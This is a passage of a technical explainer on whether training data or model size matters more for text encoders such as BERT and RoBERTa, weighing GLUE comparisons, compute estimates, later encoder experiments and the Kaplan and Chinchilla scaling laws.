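# Does pretraining data matter more than parameter count for text encoders? The evidence from BERT, RoBERTa and the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

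## The question and the quantities it turns on

A text encoder is a neural network that processes a whole passage and returns a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Programs for search, classification, tagging and question answering use these vectors as input. Anyone training an encoder has a limited amount of computation, and can use it to train a bigger network or to train the network on more text.

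Facebook's 2019 encoder RoBERTa-Base has about 125 million parameters (the weights that training adjusts), while Google's BERT-Large has about 340 million. *On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2020) reports that RoBERTa-Base still scores 2.3 points higher on average on GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. RoBERTa-Base was trained on far more text, so the result seems to show that data matters more than size, and many people have concluded that it does.

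Both "data" and "size" can mean several things, though, and so can "beats".

### How an encoder learns

BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector with information from other tokens. In a decoder, the kind of transformer used in chatbots, that information can come only from tokens to the left, and the model is trained to predict the next token. In an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, it can come from both sides. This suits the analysis of finished text but rules out ordinary next-token training, because the network would have access to the token it is supposed to predict.

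*BERT* (Devlin et al., 2018) uses masked language modelling, which hides some words in a text and trains a network to predict them. The method splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 and picks 15% of the positions at random. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a [MASK] marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. If it picks the last word of "my dog is hairy", the text usually becomes "my dog is [MASK]", but it occasionally becomes "my dog is apple" or stays the same. At each picked position, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true token, averaged over the picked positions, and training adjusts all the weights to reduce it.

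The two 10% shares look fussy, but they have a purpose. Users of the finished encoder never feed it blanks, and a network that only ever answered for blanks could neglect the vectors of ordinary words. (In practice it hardly matters once fine-tuning has followed: on one large test Devlin and colleagues got 84.2% with the mixture and 84.3% with blanks alone.)

This first stage, pretraining, needs no human labels. To fine-tune the network for a task, the developer then adds a small output layer and continues training all the weights on labelled examples. For a three-way classification with BERT-Base, the smaller, 110-million-parameter version of BERT-Large, the new layer has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results within an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's accelerator units, whereas pretraining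 BERT-Large took four days on sixteen of them.

### What GLUE measures

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tests from existing datasets. Four of them come up often in arguments about encoders.

| Task | What the model must decide | Labelled training examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither | 393,000 | Accuracy |
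| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another, yes or no | 2,500 | Accuracy |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence from the linguistics literature is grammatical | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 | Accuracy |

Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and papers usually multiply it by 100. BERT-Large's 60.6 on CoLA is therefore a correlation of 0.606, not the percentage of sentences it judged correctly. A GLUE average combines different metrics. The small tests are also noisy: RTE's development set has only about 280 examples, so one extra right answer moves the score by more than a third of a point. The organisers keep the test answers private and score submissions on a server, so most comparisons between encoders, including the 2.3 points above, use the development sets. The average behind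 the 2.3 points also leaves out a ninth test, WNLI, on which every system before BERT had done worse than always guessing the more common answer.

A lower pretraining loss does not always bring a higher score after fine-tuning (a downstream score). *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) reports training a model of BERT-Base's size with three batch sizes, the batch size being the number of sequences the network processes between updates of its weights. The text, the number of passes over it and the amount of computing were the same each time. Raising the batch size from 256 to about 8,000 improved perplexity, a restatement of the loss in which lower is better, from 3.99 to 3.77, but accuracy on MNLI went from 84.7 to 84.6 percent. A batch size of about 2,000 gave the best result on both measures, 3.68 and 85.2 percent. Changing the batch size could therefore raise accuracy by half a percentage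 point with model size and data held fixed. Batch size is part of the training recipe, along with choices such as masking, learning rate and input format. The scaling laws in this debate are fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and computing. They do not account for the recipe or predict downstream scores.

### What "more data" can mean

Suppose a model with 125 million parameters (N) makes 30 passes over a corpus of 4 billion unique tokens (U), roughly the scale of the 3.3 billion words used to train BERT. The model processes 120 billion tokens in total (D), or 960 tokens per parameter (D/N). Several changes could be called "more data", and they affect different quantities.

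| Change | Unique tokens | Passes | Processed tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 billion | 30 | 120 billion | 960 |
| Train twice as long | 4 billion | 60 | 240 billion | 1,920 |
| Collect ten times the text, train no longer | 40 billion | 3 | 120 billion | 960 |
| Swap half the corpus for text of another kind | 4 billion | 30 | 120 billion | 960 |
| Halve the model | 4 billion | 30 | 120 billion | 1,920 |

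Replacing half the corpus makes the text more varied but doesn't change the values in any of the columns. Halving the parameter count doubles the tokens per parameter, the ratio most scaling advice refers to, without adding any text.

Experiments tend to change several of these quantities at once. Liu and colleagues increased their pretraining data from 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia to 160 gigabytes by adding news, web pages and stories, and they say in a footnote that their experiments "conflate increases in data size and diversity".

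Even the count of processed tokens can be misleading. Devlin and colleagues describe a million updates of about 128,000 tokens each, or some 40 passes over their corpus. But they also mention using sequences of 128 tokens instead of 512 for the first 90% of the updates. If the batch stayed at 256 sequences throughout, BERT processed about 43 billion tokens, a third of the 128 billion it would have processed with full-length sequences.

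It is unclear whether a scaling formula fitted to decoders should count an encoder's processed tokens or its predictions. A decoder learns from a prediction at every token, but an encoder trained with 15% masking makes only 18 billion predictions when it processes 120 billion tokens. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT for comparison and found that the masked version converged only slightly more slowly. This suggests that processed tokens are the better count, but the evidence is weak because they measured accuracy on MNLI rather than the loss.

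### Parameters and compute

Parameter counts can include or exclude a model's embedding table, which stores a starting vector for each entry in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of v entries, h learned vectors for positions in the text, and vectors of width d, the table has (v + h) × d weights, in the notation of Pearce and Song (2024), *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. For BERT-Base, that is about 23 million of the 110 million parameters. RoBERTa-Base has the same layers but a larger vocabulary of 50,000, which adds about 15 million weights and accounts for the whole difference between its 125 million parameters and BERT-Base's 110 million.

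The sizes usually quoted for these models (110, 125 and 340 million) include the embedding table. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) leave it out because their curves came out cleaner that way, and approximate the rest as 12 × layers × d². On that count, BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base each have about 85 million parameters and BERT-Large has about 302 million. This makes BERT-Large 3.6 times the size of RoBERTa-Base, compared with 2.7 times on the usual figures. The gap between the two conventions shrinks as models grow, so the choice matters mainly for small models, which most encoders are. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) report that embeddings make up 53% of a model with 23 million other weights and 15% of one with 361 million.

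Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per weight for each token. Nearly all the work is multiplying vectors by matrices of weights, and each weight in such a product takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how the loss responds to each weight. This requires two more products of the same size at every matrix, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the matrix's input, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. These add 4 operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide that accompanies Google's JAX programming library, derives the same total and notes that running a finished model takes only the first 2.

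The estimate ignores the compute used to compare tokens with one another inside each layer. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, that is under 6% of the forward-pass compute for BERT-Base on 512-token sequences. For encoders, the parameter count without embeddings gives the better estimate of compute, because looking up a vector takes almost no compute and an encoder multiplies by the full embedding table only at the masked positions.

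With C fixed, N and D trade off directly, and halving the model doubles the tokens it can afford to read. The 125-million-parameter model reading 120 billion tokens uses 6 × 125 million × 120 billion = 9 × 10^19 operations. The same budget also buys the following, counting embeddings in N for simplicity:

| Parameters | Processed tokens | Passes over the 4-billion-token corpus | Tokens per parameter |
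|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5 million | 240 billion | 60 | 3,840 |
| 125 million | 120 billion | 30 | 960 |
| 250 million | 60 billion | 15 | 240 |
| 340 million | 44 billion | 11 | 130 |

Each halving of the model quadruples the tokens per parameter, since the numerator doubles while the denominator halves.

### Three questions that get confused

Devlin and colleagues tested model size and training length separately. With the text and the number of updates held constant, moving from BERT-Base to BERT-Large raised MNLI accuracy from 84.4 to 86.6. With the model held at Base, a million updates gave almost one point more than half a million. The larger model gained more, but it took about three times as much compute to train, while the longer run took only twice as much. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the same kind of relationship for decoders, and their figures give data a slight edge. Doubling model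 size lowers the loss by about 5% when model size is the only limit, and doubling the corpus lowers it by about 6% when corpus size is the only limit.

**How should a fixed training budget be divided?** The compute-optimal division is the pair of N and D with the lowest loss among all pairs that satisfy 6ND = C. Researchers usually describe it with an exponent for how fast the best N grows with C. Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent at 0.73, so most of any increase in compute goes to the model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), known as Chinchilla, puts it at about 0.50, so model and data grow together. Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend on size is compatible with the slight edge they found for data, because the edge concerns the size of the corpus and the advice concerns how long to train. In their experiments, larger models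 reached a given loss in fewer updates.

Chinchilla's optimum is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and every row of the table above has a far higher ratio. For a budget of 9 × 10^19 operations, the rule would pick a model of about 870 million parameters trained on 17 billion tokens. Taken literally, it therefore recommends a model much larger than the large encoders, so it doesn't support choosing a small one. The rule may well fail for encoders, though, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived it from decoders trained without repeating any text.

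**Which model is best when it has to run with little compute?** Suppose a company wants vectors for a billion documents of 500 tokens each. At 2 operations per parameter per token, the 125-million-parameter encoder needs about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, more than its training took in the example above. A 340-million-parameter encoder needs 3.4 × 10^20. A developer with such a job fixes N first and then trains for as long as the scores improve, well past the compute-optimal point. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget, and that developers overtrain small models to reduce the compute needed to run them. Someone choosing between RoBERTa-Base and BERT-Large for this job can rely on the GLUE result, whatever produced RoBERTa-Base's lead, because RoBERTa-Base has the higher average score and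 needs about a third as much compute per token.

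## RoBERTa-Base against BERT-Large

Arguments that pretraining data matters more than model size usually start from the GLUE development scores that Liu and colleagues published with RoBERTa. The RoBERTa-Base scores are in the appendix, and the BERT-Large scores are in an earlier table.

| Task | RoBERTa-Base (125 million parameters) | BERT-Large (340 million) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.6 | 86.6 | 1.0 |
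| QNLI | 92.8 | 92.3 | 0.5 |
| QQP | 91.9 | 91.3 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 1.6 |
| STS-B | 91.2 | 90.0 | 1.2 |
| MRPC | 90.2 | 88.0 | 2.2 |
| CoLA | 63.6 | 60.6 | 3.0 |
| RTE | 78.7 | 70.4 | 8.3 |
| Average | 86.4 | 84.1 | 2.3 |

In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In QQP and MRPC, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in STS-B it rates how similar they are.

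RoBERTa-Base beats BERT-Large on all eight tasks with little more than a third of the parameters, but its lead is very uneven. RTE accounts for 8.3 of the 18.4 points in the last column, and its development set is so small that 8.3 points is only about 23 examples. Without RTE, the average lead falls from 2.3 points to 1.4.

### Where the BERT-Large scores come from

Liu and colleagues copied the BERT-Large scores in this table rather than training the model themselves. They credited the scores to Devlin and colleagues, whose paper gives development scores for BERT-Large on only three of the eight tasks. The MNLI score matches, but the other two differ slightly. Devlin and colleagues report 87.8 on MRPC, where this table has 88.0, and 93.7 on SST-2, where it has 93.2. Liu and colleagues use 93.7 in another table. *XLNet* (2019), which introduced a rival encoder, prints the same eight numbers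 as this table and credits them to an anonymous preprint on multi-task training.

These discrepancies are too small to change the ranking, but a better BERT-Large shrinks the gap considerably. *XLNet* also lists the best scores from three BERT-Large variants: the original, one that hides whole words instead of fragments, and one that skips next-sentence prediction, BERT's second pretraining task, in which the model guesses whether two passages were adjacent in the source text. The best-of-three scores average 85.3, which cuts RoBERTa-Base's lead to 1.1 points and puts BERT-Large 0.1 points ahead on CoLA. Taking the best of three favours BERT somewhat, but all three variants are the same size and were trained on the same text.

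Part of the RTE lead may come from extra labelled data. Liu and colleagues mention in a table caption that they fine-tuned for RTE, STS-B and MRPC starting from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI, a far larger dataset for much the same task as RTE. Their main text mentions this only for the test-set submissions, and describes the development scores as using each task's own data. *MPNet* (2020), which introduced another encoder, used the MNLI start to match RoBERTa's procedure. The ambiguity about the development scores matters because Devlin and colleagues had already found that also training on MNLI improved RTE substantially.

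Fine-tuning on examples from outside the task probably doesn't explain the whole gap between RoBERTa-Base and BERT-Large on RTE. *Cramming* (Geiping and Goldstein, 2022) sets rules that limit fine-tuning to each task's own examples, and it lists RoBERTa-Base at 77.3, close to the original 78.7. But it also lists BERT-Base at 59.2, while *MPNet* lists the same published model at 68.6. That difference is larger than the gap between RoBERTa-Base and BERT-Large.

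Scores also vary with the randomness in pretraining. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT-Base 25 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. On most GLUE tasks the original BERT-Base scored within the range of the 25 new models, but on QQP it beat all 25. RoBERTa-Base and BERT-Large each come from a single training run, so a lead of half a point on one task is weak evidence about the procedures that produced them.

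Still, RoBERTa-Base is very likely the better encoder. It leads on every task in the original comparison, including the large ones where noise is small. The cause of its lead is much less clear.

### What the two models cost to train

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Base for 500,000 updates, each on 8,192 sequences (they write "8K") of 512 tokens, so it processed 2.1 trillion tokens. BERT-Large had a million updates on 256 sequences each and processed at most 131 billion tokens.

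BERT-Large probably processed closer to 43 billion tokens, because the first 90% of its training used short sequences. Sellam and colleagues describe the same schedule and say they used full-length sequences in their own runs partly to expose the model to more tokens.

The number of unique tokens is harder to determine because Liu and colleagues give the size of their corpus only in gigabytes. *XLNet* reports 3.87 billion tokens in 13 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, and 32.9 billion in a mixed corpus of about 158 gigabytes. At those rates, RoBERTa's 160 gigabytes would hold roughly 33 to 48 billion tokens.

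| | RoBERTa-Base | BERT-Large, if all sequences were full-length | BERT-Large, with short sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed tokens | 2.1 trillion | 131 billion | 43 billion |
| Unique tokens | 33–48 billion | 3.9 billion | 3.9 billion |
| Passes over the corpus | 45–65 | 34 | 11 |
| Tokens per parameter, embeddings included | 16,800 | 385 | 125 |
| Training compute, embeddings excluded | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 7.7 × 10^19 |

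By these estimates, RoBERTa-Base, the smaller model, took 4.5 to 14 times as much compute to train as BERT-Large. Including the embedding table would raise the range to 6 to 18 times, but that overstates the compute.

Estimates from hardware give a similar answer. Geiping and Goldstein calculate that the machines could have performed at most 13,824 × 10^18 operations when training RoBERTa-Base and 680 × 10^18 when training BERT. The BERT figure is for the 16 chips on which Devlin and colleagues trained BERT-Base. BERT-Large ran on four times as many chips for the same four days, so its maximum is around 2,700 × 10^18, or a fifth of RoBERTa-Base's.

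Facebook's team made RoBERTa-Base better than Google's larger BERT-Large by using several times as much compute to train it. The comparison therefore cannot settle how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. A fair test would have to train the larger model with the same amount of compute.

### What the new recipe contributed

RoBERTa-Base has the same layers as BERT-Base, but Liu and colleagues changed much of the training procedure. They tested several of the changes separately on a model of BERT-Base's size, training only on books and Wikipedia and using roughly as much compute as BERT's million updates.

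| Change | MNLI before and after | SST-2 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing new tokens to hide on every pass | 84.3 → 84.0 | 92.5 → 92.9 |
| Dropping next-sentence prediction and filling sequences with consecutive sentences | 84.0 → 84.7 | 92.9 → 92.5 |
| Raising the batch size from 256 to about 8,000 | 84.7 → 84.6 | 92.7 → 92.8 |

BERT's original code chose which tokens to hide while preparing the data. It made ten copies of each sequence with different tokens hidden, so the model saw each copy four times over 40 passes. Liu and colleagues instead chose the tokens again each time the model saw a sequence, a method called dynamic masking. This made little difference to the scores at BERT's training length, but they expected it to become crucial in longer runs.

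RoBERTa's result for next-sentence prediction contradicts BERT's ablation. Devlin and colleagues found that removing the task lowered accuracy by half a point on MNLI and 3.5 points on QNLI. Liu and colleagues suggest that this experiment may have removed the task while still feeding the model pairs of separate passages. When they filled each sequence with continuous text instead, accuracy no longer dropped.

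Large batches mostly save time, because many processors can work on one batch at once. *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) had already reported training BERT with batches of over 32,000 sequences by adjusting the update size separately for each layer. This cut the training time from three days to 76 minutes without lowering the model's quality.

Liu and colleagues give no scores for their remaining changes. They adopted the larger vocabulary because it can encode any text, although early experiments showed slightly worse results on some tasks. They also tuned the learning rate and its warm-up length for each setting. Training was very sensitive to a small constant in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, and tuning it sometimes improved results.

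At BERT's budget, the measured changes raise the MNLI score from 84.3 to 84.6. The finished RoBERTa-Base scores 87.6, but for that model Liu and colleagues also increased the number of updates sixteenfold, used ten times as much text and switched to the new vocabulary. Most of RoBERTa-Base's improvement over BERT-Base on MNLI, around three points, therefore came from longer training and more text. The recipe changes may have helped more in the long training run than in the short one, but Liu and colleagues did not repeat the ablations at full length.

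RoBERTa-Base also improves on BERT-Base by about three points averaged across GLUE. Aßenmacher and Heumann wanted to make this same-size comparison but could not find development scores for BERT-Base. *MPNet* later reported BERT-Base scores that average 83.1, against 86.4 for RoBERTa-Base.

### What the controlled runs show

RoBERTa's appendix also contains a much better experiment on data and size than the famous comparison. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, which has the same layers as BERT-Large, in four stages of increasing data and training length. Every row below uses the RoBERTa recipe.

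| Model | Text | Updates | Compute (RoBERTa-Base = 1) | MNLI | RTE | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 160 GB | 500,000 | 1 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 86.4 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 16 GB | 100,000 | 0.7 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 160 GB | 100,000 | 0.7 | 89.3 | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 160 GB | 300,000 | 2.1 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 160 GB | 500,000 | 3.6 | 90.2 | 86.6 | 88.9 |

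The second row is the strongest evidence against the popular reading of RoBERTa. Its large model was trained with the same recipe as RoBERTa-Base, but with a tenth of the text, a fifth of the processed tokens and about 70% of the compute (57% if the embedding table is counted). It scored higher on six of the eight tasks and tied on QQP and MRPC, for an average lead of 1.5 points.

Training on ten times as much text for the same number of updates raised the MNLI score by 0.3 points. The score on SQuAD, a reading test in which the model marks the answer to a question inside a passage, rose by 0.4. But the GLUE average rose by less than 0.1 because RTE fell by 1.8 points. That fall is five questions out of roughly 280 and could easily be chance, as could some of the small gains on other tasks. Without RTE, the average gain is about a third of a point.

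It is also unclear how much of even that gain came from the corpus being larger and how much from it being more varied, because the added text made it both. Liu and colleagues did not test a tenfold increase in text at Base size, where the effect might be different.

Training five times as long on the larger corpus raised scores more, by 0.9 points on MNLI, 1.7 on SQuAD 2.0 and 1.0 on the GLUE average.

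Model size had an even larger effect. The models in the first and last rows of the table were trained on the same text for the same number of updates, and the larger one scores 2.6 points higher both on MNLI and on average. The runs also differ in learning rate and warm-up, which Liu and colleagues tuned separately for each size, but a fair comparison requires that.

These gains took different amounts of compute, so I compare them per doubling of compute. Moving from Base to Large multiplies the compute per token by 3.6, or 1.8 doublings, and gains 1.4 MNLI points per doubling. Training RoBERTa-Large five times as long is 2.3 doublings and gains 0.4 points per doubling. Extending the Base run sixteenfold, with ten times as much text, gained only 0.75 points per doubling. These rates are rough, because the starting points differ and accuracy gets harder to raise near the top. At the budgets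 Liu and colleagues used, however, increasing model size raised accuracy more per doubling than longer training did, even with more text.

The *XLNet* experiments provide a check from a different lab. A model of BERT-Large's size, trained on BERT's books and Wikipedia with a better objective than BERT's, roughly matched RoBERTa-Base, which is smaller but was trained on far more text. XLNet predicts hidden tokens one after another in a random order, so each prediction can use the earlier ones. This version kept most of BERT's training settings but used full-length sequences throughout. It processed about 131 billion tokens, a sixteenth as many as RoBERTa-Base. Its GLUE average was 87.0, and it scored higher than RoBERTa-Base on four tasks and slightly lower on the other four. XLNet's training method needs some extra computation per token, but this version probably still used much less compute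 than RoBERTa-Base.

The same caution applies to RoBERTa-Large's result on 16 gigabytes of text, where it scores 3.8 points higher than BERT-Large on average. Liu and colleagues present this as the gain from their recipe "when controlling for training data", but they controlled only for unique tokens. RoBERTa-Large processed about 419 billion tokens in that run, three to ten times as many as BERT-Large, so some of the gain comes from longer training.

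### How BERT-Large could be undertrained

Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT "was significantly undertrained". This seems to conflict with Chinchilla's optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, since BERT-Large had between 125 and 385 and RoBERTa-Base had 800 times the optimum.

"Undertrained" has two meanings here. Liu and colleagues mean that the same model would have improved with more training. By Chinchilla's ratio, a model is undertrained if a smaller model trained on more tokens would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. A model can easily be undertrained in the first sense and overtrained by Chinchilla's ratio.

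A little calculus makes the difference precise. Write L(N, D) for the loss of a model with N parameters after D processed tokens. A fixed budget fixes the product N × D, so raising D by 1% means lowering N by about 1%. At the compute-optimal point the two effects on the loss cancel:

∂L/∂ln N = ∂L/∂ln D.

Both sides are negative, since more parameters and more tokens each lower the loss. Above the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the right-hand side is closer to zero than the left, so another 1% of tokens still lowers the loss, but by less than another 1% of parameters would. More tokens stop lowering the loss only much later, when the right-hand side reaches zero.

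The RoBERTa runs fit this description, although they measure accuracy after fine-tuning rather than loss. RoBERTa-Large was still improving at around 5,900 tokens per parameter, and Liu and colleagues thought their longest run would benefit from further training. Yet the same increase in compute improved accuracy more when they used it to train a larger model.

Repeated text complicates the comparison of tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their decoders on each text once, but BERT-Large trained repeatedly on a corpus of 3.9 billion tokens, or only 11 unique tokens per parameter. If the repeats had been useless, BERT-Large would have been short of data even by Chinchilla's ratio.

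Text encoders clearly learn something from repeated passes over the same text. RoBERTa-Large did very well after around 100 passes over the 16-gigabyte corpus. Sellam and colleagues trained BERT-Base on books and Wikipedia for both one million and two million updates, and released the longer-trained models because they performed better. Dynamic masking is one reason repeats would help, since it hides different words on each pass and the model has to make different predictions.

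### Recipe, size and text in later experiments

Aßenmacher and Heumann, who calculated the 2.3-point lead, attributed it to the larger corpus "in conjunction with the optimised training" and did not try to separate the two effects. They also objected that researchers who introduced a new encoder often trained a version on BERT's corpus, to make the comparison fair, but did not train BERT on the new, larger corpus. These experiments therefore did not test how BERT's recipe would perform with more text. Aßenmacher and Heumann recommended that anyone claiming that one model is better should specify the size, quality and domain of the corpus and the length of training.

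Two later projects held more of these things constant, using far less compute than RoBERTa. In one, Geiping and Goldstein trained encoders for one day on a single GPU. BERT's original recipe produced a nearly useless model, with a GLUE average of 52.2. Their revised recipe reached 78.6 on the same hardware, against 80.9 for the published BERT-Base. Restoring the original architecture, except for a few changes needed for stable training, lowered the score by about two points. Restoring BERT's training text lowered it by about one point, and restoring a near-original training schedule lowered it by half a point.

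The choice of text mattered more in that setting than Liu and colleagues' result would suggest. Geiping and Goldstein compared corpora with the batch size and training time fixed, and MNLI scores were 79.8 for books and Wikipedia and 79.1 for C4, a large collection of web pages. They then removed web passages that the tokenizer compressed badly, such as leftover HTML code, and put passages made of common words first. These changes, along with a larger sample to choose from, raised the C4 score to 81.9. The 2.8-point gain is about the size of the gap between RoBERTa-Base and RoBERTa-Large and required no extra training time. However, these models were trained for one day on a single pass through their text, so better text may matter less for a model trained long enough to go through everything available.

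With one day of training on a single processor, changing the model's size made almost no difference. Larger models learned more from each token, but smaller ones processed more tokens, and all of them ended with a loss of around 1.9.

When Geiping and Goldstein gave their recipe 16 times as much compute, the model reached 86.5 on MNLI, level with the 86.6 they list for RoBERTa-Base. They estimated that this still took only 1.5% of RoBERTa-Base's hardware budget. But RTE stayed at 53.4, against 77.3 for RoBERTa-Base, and CoLA at 42.9, against 60.2. Both tasks have few labelled examples, so the encoder depends more on what it learned in pretraining. They suspected that a model might have to read much more text before it does well on CoLA, though they also thought their fine-tuning settings might suit the task badly. If they were right about the text, RoBERTa's much larger training run gave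 it an ability that a better recipe could not, and the MNLI score alone would not have shown this.

In *MosaicBERT*, Portes, Trott and colleagues (2023) ran a longer test of model size. They trained their encoder in two sizes, Base with 137 million parameters and Large with 430 million, for two passes each over the same C4 text with almost the same recipe. On eight A100 processors, Base finished in about 25 hours and Large in nearly 70. Base had the higher average GLUE score for the first 25 hours, but Large then overtook it and reached 85.5 at around 50 hours.

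The first 25 hours of training support Portes and colleagues' conclusion that bigger is not always better. The later hours are less informative because Large overtook Base at about the point where Base's training ended, and the experiment did not include a Base model trained for 50 hours. On some tasks, including QQP and SST-2, Base's best score already equalled Large's. The experiment does show that a training budget can be too small for a large encoder to outperform a smaller one. This could reconcile its results with RoBERTa's, since even the shortest RoBERTa-Large run used several times as many tokens as either MosaicBERT model processed.

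MosaicBERT tested changes to standard BERT one at a time, all at Base size. Hiding 30% of the tokens instead of 15% raised the average score slightly without slowing training. Storing some intermediate numbers at lower precision made training much faster. Adding a gate to the layers' feedforward part improved accuracy but slowed training, because it added parameters. With all the changes together, the model reached a GLUE average of 83.2 in 4.6 hours, while ordinary BERT-Base took 11.5 hours on the same text and machine. A developer with a fixed number of hours could therefore train on more text with the faster recipe.

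ModernBERT, released in 2024, raised the same problem as the comparison of RoBERTa with BERT. Its developers reported higher scores than DeBERTaV3, a strong 2021 encoder from Microsoft, but disclosed too little about their training text for anyone to tell whether the architecture or the data was responsible. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) answered part of this question for French in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*. They already had one French encoder built like RoBERTa and one built like DeBERTaV3, both trained on the same public corpus of 275 billion tokens. They trained a French ModernBERT of the same Base size on that corpus, and a second ModernBERT on a filtered corpus of a trillion tokens.

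| Model | Text | Entity tagging (F1) | Question answering (F1) | Review classification | Paraphrase | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa type | Shared corpus | 91.99 | 80.39 | 95.07 | 92.00 | 81.75 |
| DeBERTaV3 type | Shared corpus | 93.40 | 83.04 | 95.63 | 93.06 | 84.82 |
| ModernBERT | Shared corpus | 92.03 | 81.34 | 95.18 | 92.79 | 83.28 |
| ModernBERT | Larger filtered corpus | 91.80 | 81.11 | 95.04 | 92.55 | 83.66 |

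F1 here measures how well the model finds the right names or answer text. The other columns show accuracy, and each score is the average of five fine-tuning runs.

When both models were trained on the same text, the order reversed. The DeBERTaV3 model scored higher on every task, although it made only one pass over the corpus and ModernBERT made more than three, training on a trillion tokens. Antoun and colleagues credit DeBERTaV3's architecture and its training task. During pretraining, a small helper network replaces some of the tokens with guesses, and the main model has to spot the replacements. The main model therefore gets a training signal from every token, whereas ordinary masked language modelling provides one only at the hidden positions.

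The DeBERTaV3 model also used more compute per token. Its single pass took about 2,700 hours of processor time, while ModernBERT processed its trillion tokens in 1,300. ModernBERT therefore processed more tokens with less compute, and neither measure predicts the scores. Part of the difference in processor time comes from software optimisations in ModernBERT that the DeBERTa code lacked.

The two ModernBERT runs test the effect of data more cleanly than Liu and colleagues' runs, because both used the same model and recipe and processed a trillion tokens. More than tripling the unique text and filtering it for quality let the model reach its plateau sooner but left the final scores almost unchanged. Antoun and colleagues describe small gains on three tasks, but the averages in their table are higher only for entailment and for exact matches in question answering, and the differences are mostly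 within the variation between fine-tuning runs. They suspect that either extra text brings diminishing returns or the French tests are too easy to show an improvement.

The second explanation cannot be complete, because the same tests clearly separate the recipes. On entailment, the closest French counterpart to MNLI, the RoBERTa-type and DeBERTaV3-type models score three points apart with the same corpus and nominal size. That gap is larger than the gain Liu and colleagues got on MNLI by going from RoBERTa-Base to RoBERTa-Large.

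## Kaplan et al. (2020) and the case for larger models

The RoBERTa appendix compares a handful of encoders. In 2020 a team at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, measured the effects of model size and data on a far larger scale, using decoders. They concluded that most of any extra compute should go towards a larger model, and that "big models may be more important than big data".

### The experiment

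The main models range from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the embedding table. Their training text, WebText2, consists of 20.3 million web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 points. It contains about 23 billion tokens, of which Kaplan and colleagues held back 660 million to measure the loss on unseen text.

Most runs had the same schedule of 250,000 updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. This came to 131 billion processed tokens, or about six passes over the corpus. The learning rate rose during a 3,000-update warmup and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. Kaplan and colleagues usually measured the loss after a small amount of training partway through one of these long runs, instead of training a separate short one.

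To measure the effect of corpus size, Kaplan et al. trained a model with about 700 million parameters on subsets of WebText2, the smallest of which had 22 million tokens. They ended each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling.

### The laws for size and data

The first law covers a model with plenty of text and plenty of training time, so that only its size holds it back:

L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076, with Nc ≈ 8.8 × 10^13.

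L is the loss, N is the parameter count excluding embeddings, and Nc is a fitted constant, the size at which the formula would give a loss of 1. The value of Nc depends on the tokenizer, so it has no deeper meaning. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 for a model with 100 million parameters and 2.38 for one with a billion.

The second law covers a large model with a limited corpus:

L(D) = (Dc/D)^0.095, with Dc ≈ 5.4 × 10^13.

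Kaplan and colleagues use D both for the size of the corpus and for the number of tokens a model processes. Here D is the corpus size, which corresponds to unique tokens (U), and the model may read them several times. Both exponents are small, so returns diminish quickly. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times the parameters or 1,500 times the text.

A joint formula covers models that are short of both:

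L(N, U) = [(Nc/N)^(0.076/0.103) + Uc/U]^0.103.

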